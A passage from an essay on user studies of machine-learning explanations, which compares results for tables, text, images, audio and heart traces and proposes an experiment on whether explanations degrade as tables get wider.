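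In another case, no explanation helped. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but classified it as negative after a program changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". Participants saw a counterfactual that changed "bittersweet" to "sappy", "form" to "link" and "rich" to "unique". This counterfactual was valid, but it didn't help them judge "teary" or "devoid". Only seven of 13 participants were right after seeing explanations.

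A counterfactual in a table may be easier to apply to new cases than one in text, because numbers have an order. Someone who learns that an income of 52 would be enough can usually assume that 60 would be too. Words like "sappy" and "teary" have no such order. This could explain why the decision-boundary method did better with the table, if that difference is real.

The test questions could also explain the difference. For the table, a program changed one to three values at random, which mostly produced descriptions of people who could exist. For the reviews, it replaced up to five words with related ones, and Hase and Bansal admit that some of the results would not appear in a real review. Participants may have found it hard to predict the model's output for "vibrant with devoid events" whatever explanation they had. With only one dataset of each kind, the experiment can't separate the effect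 of text in general from the effect of these particular reviews.

Participants' ratings show a similar pattern to the accuracy figures. On the scale from 1 to 7, they rated four of the five explanations higher for the table than for the reviews. Prototypes were the exception, with 4.20 for the table and 4.45 for the reviews, but that difference is uncertain by about 1.3 points either way.

### What people preferred for images, text, sound and heart traces

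In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) collected far more answers than the other team but asked an easier question. They showed people a data point, a neural network's prediction for it and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. After removing careless participants, they had 4,970 answers from 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

The researchers ran a separate study for each of four kinds of data: small photographs of ten kinds of object, positive and negative tweets, recordings of ten spoken words, and heart traces (ECGs) showing five types of heartbeat. For the recordings, participants watched a video of the sound wave while the audio played.

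One of the explanations showed the training examples most similar to the data point, judged by the network's embeddings. Like counterfactuals and class prototypes, these are whole data points that people have to interpret. The other explanations marked or scored parts of the data point. The table shows how often people chose each explanation when it was one of the two offered. If people had no preference, every figure would be 50%.

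| Explanation | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heart traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | not tested | not tested |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Saliency maps | 39.4% | not tested | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | not tested | 48.1% | 42.0% |

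Training examples were the clear favourite for photographs, sounds and heart traces, but came third of four for tweets. The 95% intervals are ±2.5 to ±5.3 points, so this change in ranking is much larger than the noise.

This goes against Molnar's expectation that people can usually interpret texts. A likely reason is that the examples were poor matches. For the tweet "Cooking with my stepfather", the network's nearest training examples were about jogging with a mother, shopping with a friend and a glee club party. Participants could read these without seeing how they related to the prediction. In the other three studies, the examples often looked or sounded very similar to the data point.

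Training examples also had stronger competition for tweets. People chose SHAP, which scores each feature's contribution, 60% of the time for tweets but only about a third of the time in the other studies, presumably because a highlighted word means more to them than a highlighted stretch of a sound wave. The other competing methods varied between the four studies, so the percentages for training examples aren't directly comparable.

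The heart traces are the most interesting case for Molnar's claim, and they fit his point that structure matters more than the number of features. A heart trace is a long series of voltage readings that would be as unreadable as any wide table if printed as numbers, but anyone can compare its shape with another's when both are drawn as curves. But most participants presumably couldn't tell a normal heartbeat from a dangerous one, so they could only judge whether the curves looked alike. Even the question that Jeyakumar and colleagues used to catch careless participants didn't require medical knowledge here, because it gave the correct label and asked whether the network had predicted it.

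Reviewers raised this objection and several others in the peer reviews that the NeurIPS conference published with the paper. One doubted that laypeople should judge explanations of heart traces. Another pointed out that nobody had told participants what "better" meant. A third suggested asking people to guess the network's prediction with and without explanations, which would have been a simulation test. Reviewers also suspected that colours, resolution and other display choices had influenced the results.

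An explanation can also score lower in a preference test because it is accurate. If a network recognises an aeroplane mainly by the sky around it, a heat map will highlight the sky. Jeyakumar and colleagues observed that people tend to like such explanations less, because they expect the aeroplane itself to matter. Three similar photographs of aeroplanes look much more sensible but don't show that the network relies on the sky. So the 89.6% for photographs shows that people like looking at similar pictures, and they might well have learned more from the heat map.

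Jeyakumar and colleagues left out tables, arguing that people typically use linear models or decision trees for them, which are already interpretable. A single small tree is interpretable, but many models for tabular data combine hundreds of trees and are not. So only Hase and Bansal compared a table with another kind of data using explanations that show data points, and neither they nor Jeyakumar and colleagues varied the number of features.

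### Later studies of text and tables

In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) therefore alternates between studying and testing. Limited memory may partly explain Hase and Bansal's weak results in the forward test, and it would matter even more with long rows.

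Much of the newer work on tabular data measures which explanations people prefer. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* presents a model of how people choose between counterfactuals, based on how much effort each change would require. The model predicted their choices correctly 84.37% of the time, far more often than proximity did in the pilot. A bank could use such a model to suggest changes that suit an applicant, but the model doesn't measure what the applicant would learn about the bank's decisions.

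*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) tests whether explanations improve when developers choose columns that are easy to understand as well as informative. In September 2026, participants rated 20 explanations from two datasets. Each model used only five columns, and the researchers dropped the questions about whether an explanation mentioned the most relevant columns, because participants couldn't see the ones that had been left out. The study therefore examines how familiar the columns are, not how many there are. An experiment on wide tables has to separate the effects of familiarity and number, since a table with 500 columns usually has more obscure ones than a table with five.

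### The experiment that is missing

To test Molnar's claim directly, researchers would have to vary the number of columns and keep everything else the same. They could use an invented table of household spending, with one column for each product, such as tea, soap or candles. These products are all familiar, so adding columns would not introduce obscure terms. A model would use the amounts spent to predict whether a household will renew its loyalty card.

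The table has 5, 50 or 500 columns, but the model always uses just three of them, with the same weights. Every participant works with all three widths, in random order. The researchers pick the three products at random, so that common sense doesn't help, and use different ones each time, so that nobody can carry over what they learned.

For each width, participants study 16 households with the model's predictions. One group sees nothing else. A second group also sees a counterfactual for each household, printed as a whole row next to the original. A third sees only the list of changes, such as "tea: £9 instead of £4". If each counterfactual changes one value, the third group reads 32 amounts at every width. The second group has to search through 160 amounts with 5 columns, 1,600 with 50 and 16,000 with 500.

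All participants then predict the model's output for 20 new households, without explanations. Each question gives the amounts for five products, including the three that matter, and states that the household's other spending is average. The questions are equally long at every width, so only the study material gets harder to read as width increases. The model's two possible predictions should each apply to half of the new households. The researchers should record how long people spend reading, because some will give up on the 500 columns and others will take an hour.

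If Molnar is right about whole data points, accuracy in the group shown whole rows should fall as the table gets wider. If a list of changes avoids the problem, accuracy in the group shown lists should stay about the same. If neither group did better than the group without explanations, even with five columns, table width would not be the main obstacle.

The experiment needs many more people than Hase and Bansal had. Suppose participants are right about 70% of the time, and the drop in accuracy from 5 to 500 columns varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, not counting chance variation in individual answers. With 100 people in each group, the researchers could then estimate, to within about five points, how much larger the drop is with whole rows than with lists.

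Testing 300 people is expensive, and researchers have begun to use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can do the task without using the explanations. They would be especially unsuitable here because the experiment tests whether people can process 16,000 amounts at once, which a language model can do.

Class prototypes need a separate group of participants, who would see a typical household that renews its card and a typical one that doesn't. A prototype has no list of changes, so it is natural to compare the plain row to the same row with the three relevant columns marked. The recipe experiment didn't make this comparison.

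The researchers should then repeat the experiment with a model that spreads its weight over all the columns, like the bank's model with 200 equal weights. With 500 columns, the list of changes might then have dozens of lines, and showing only the changes might no longer help.
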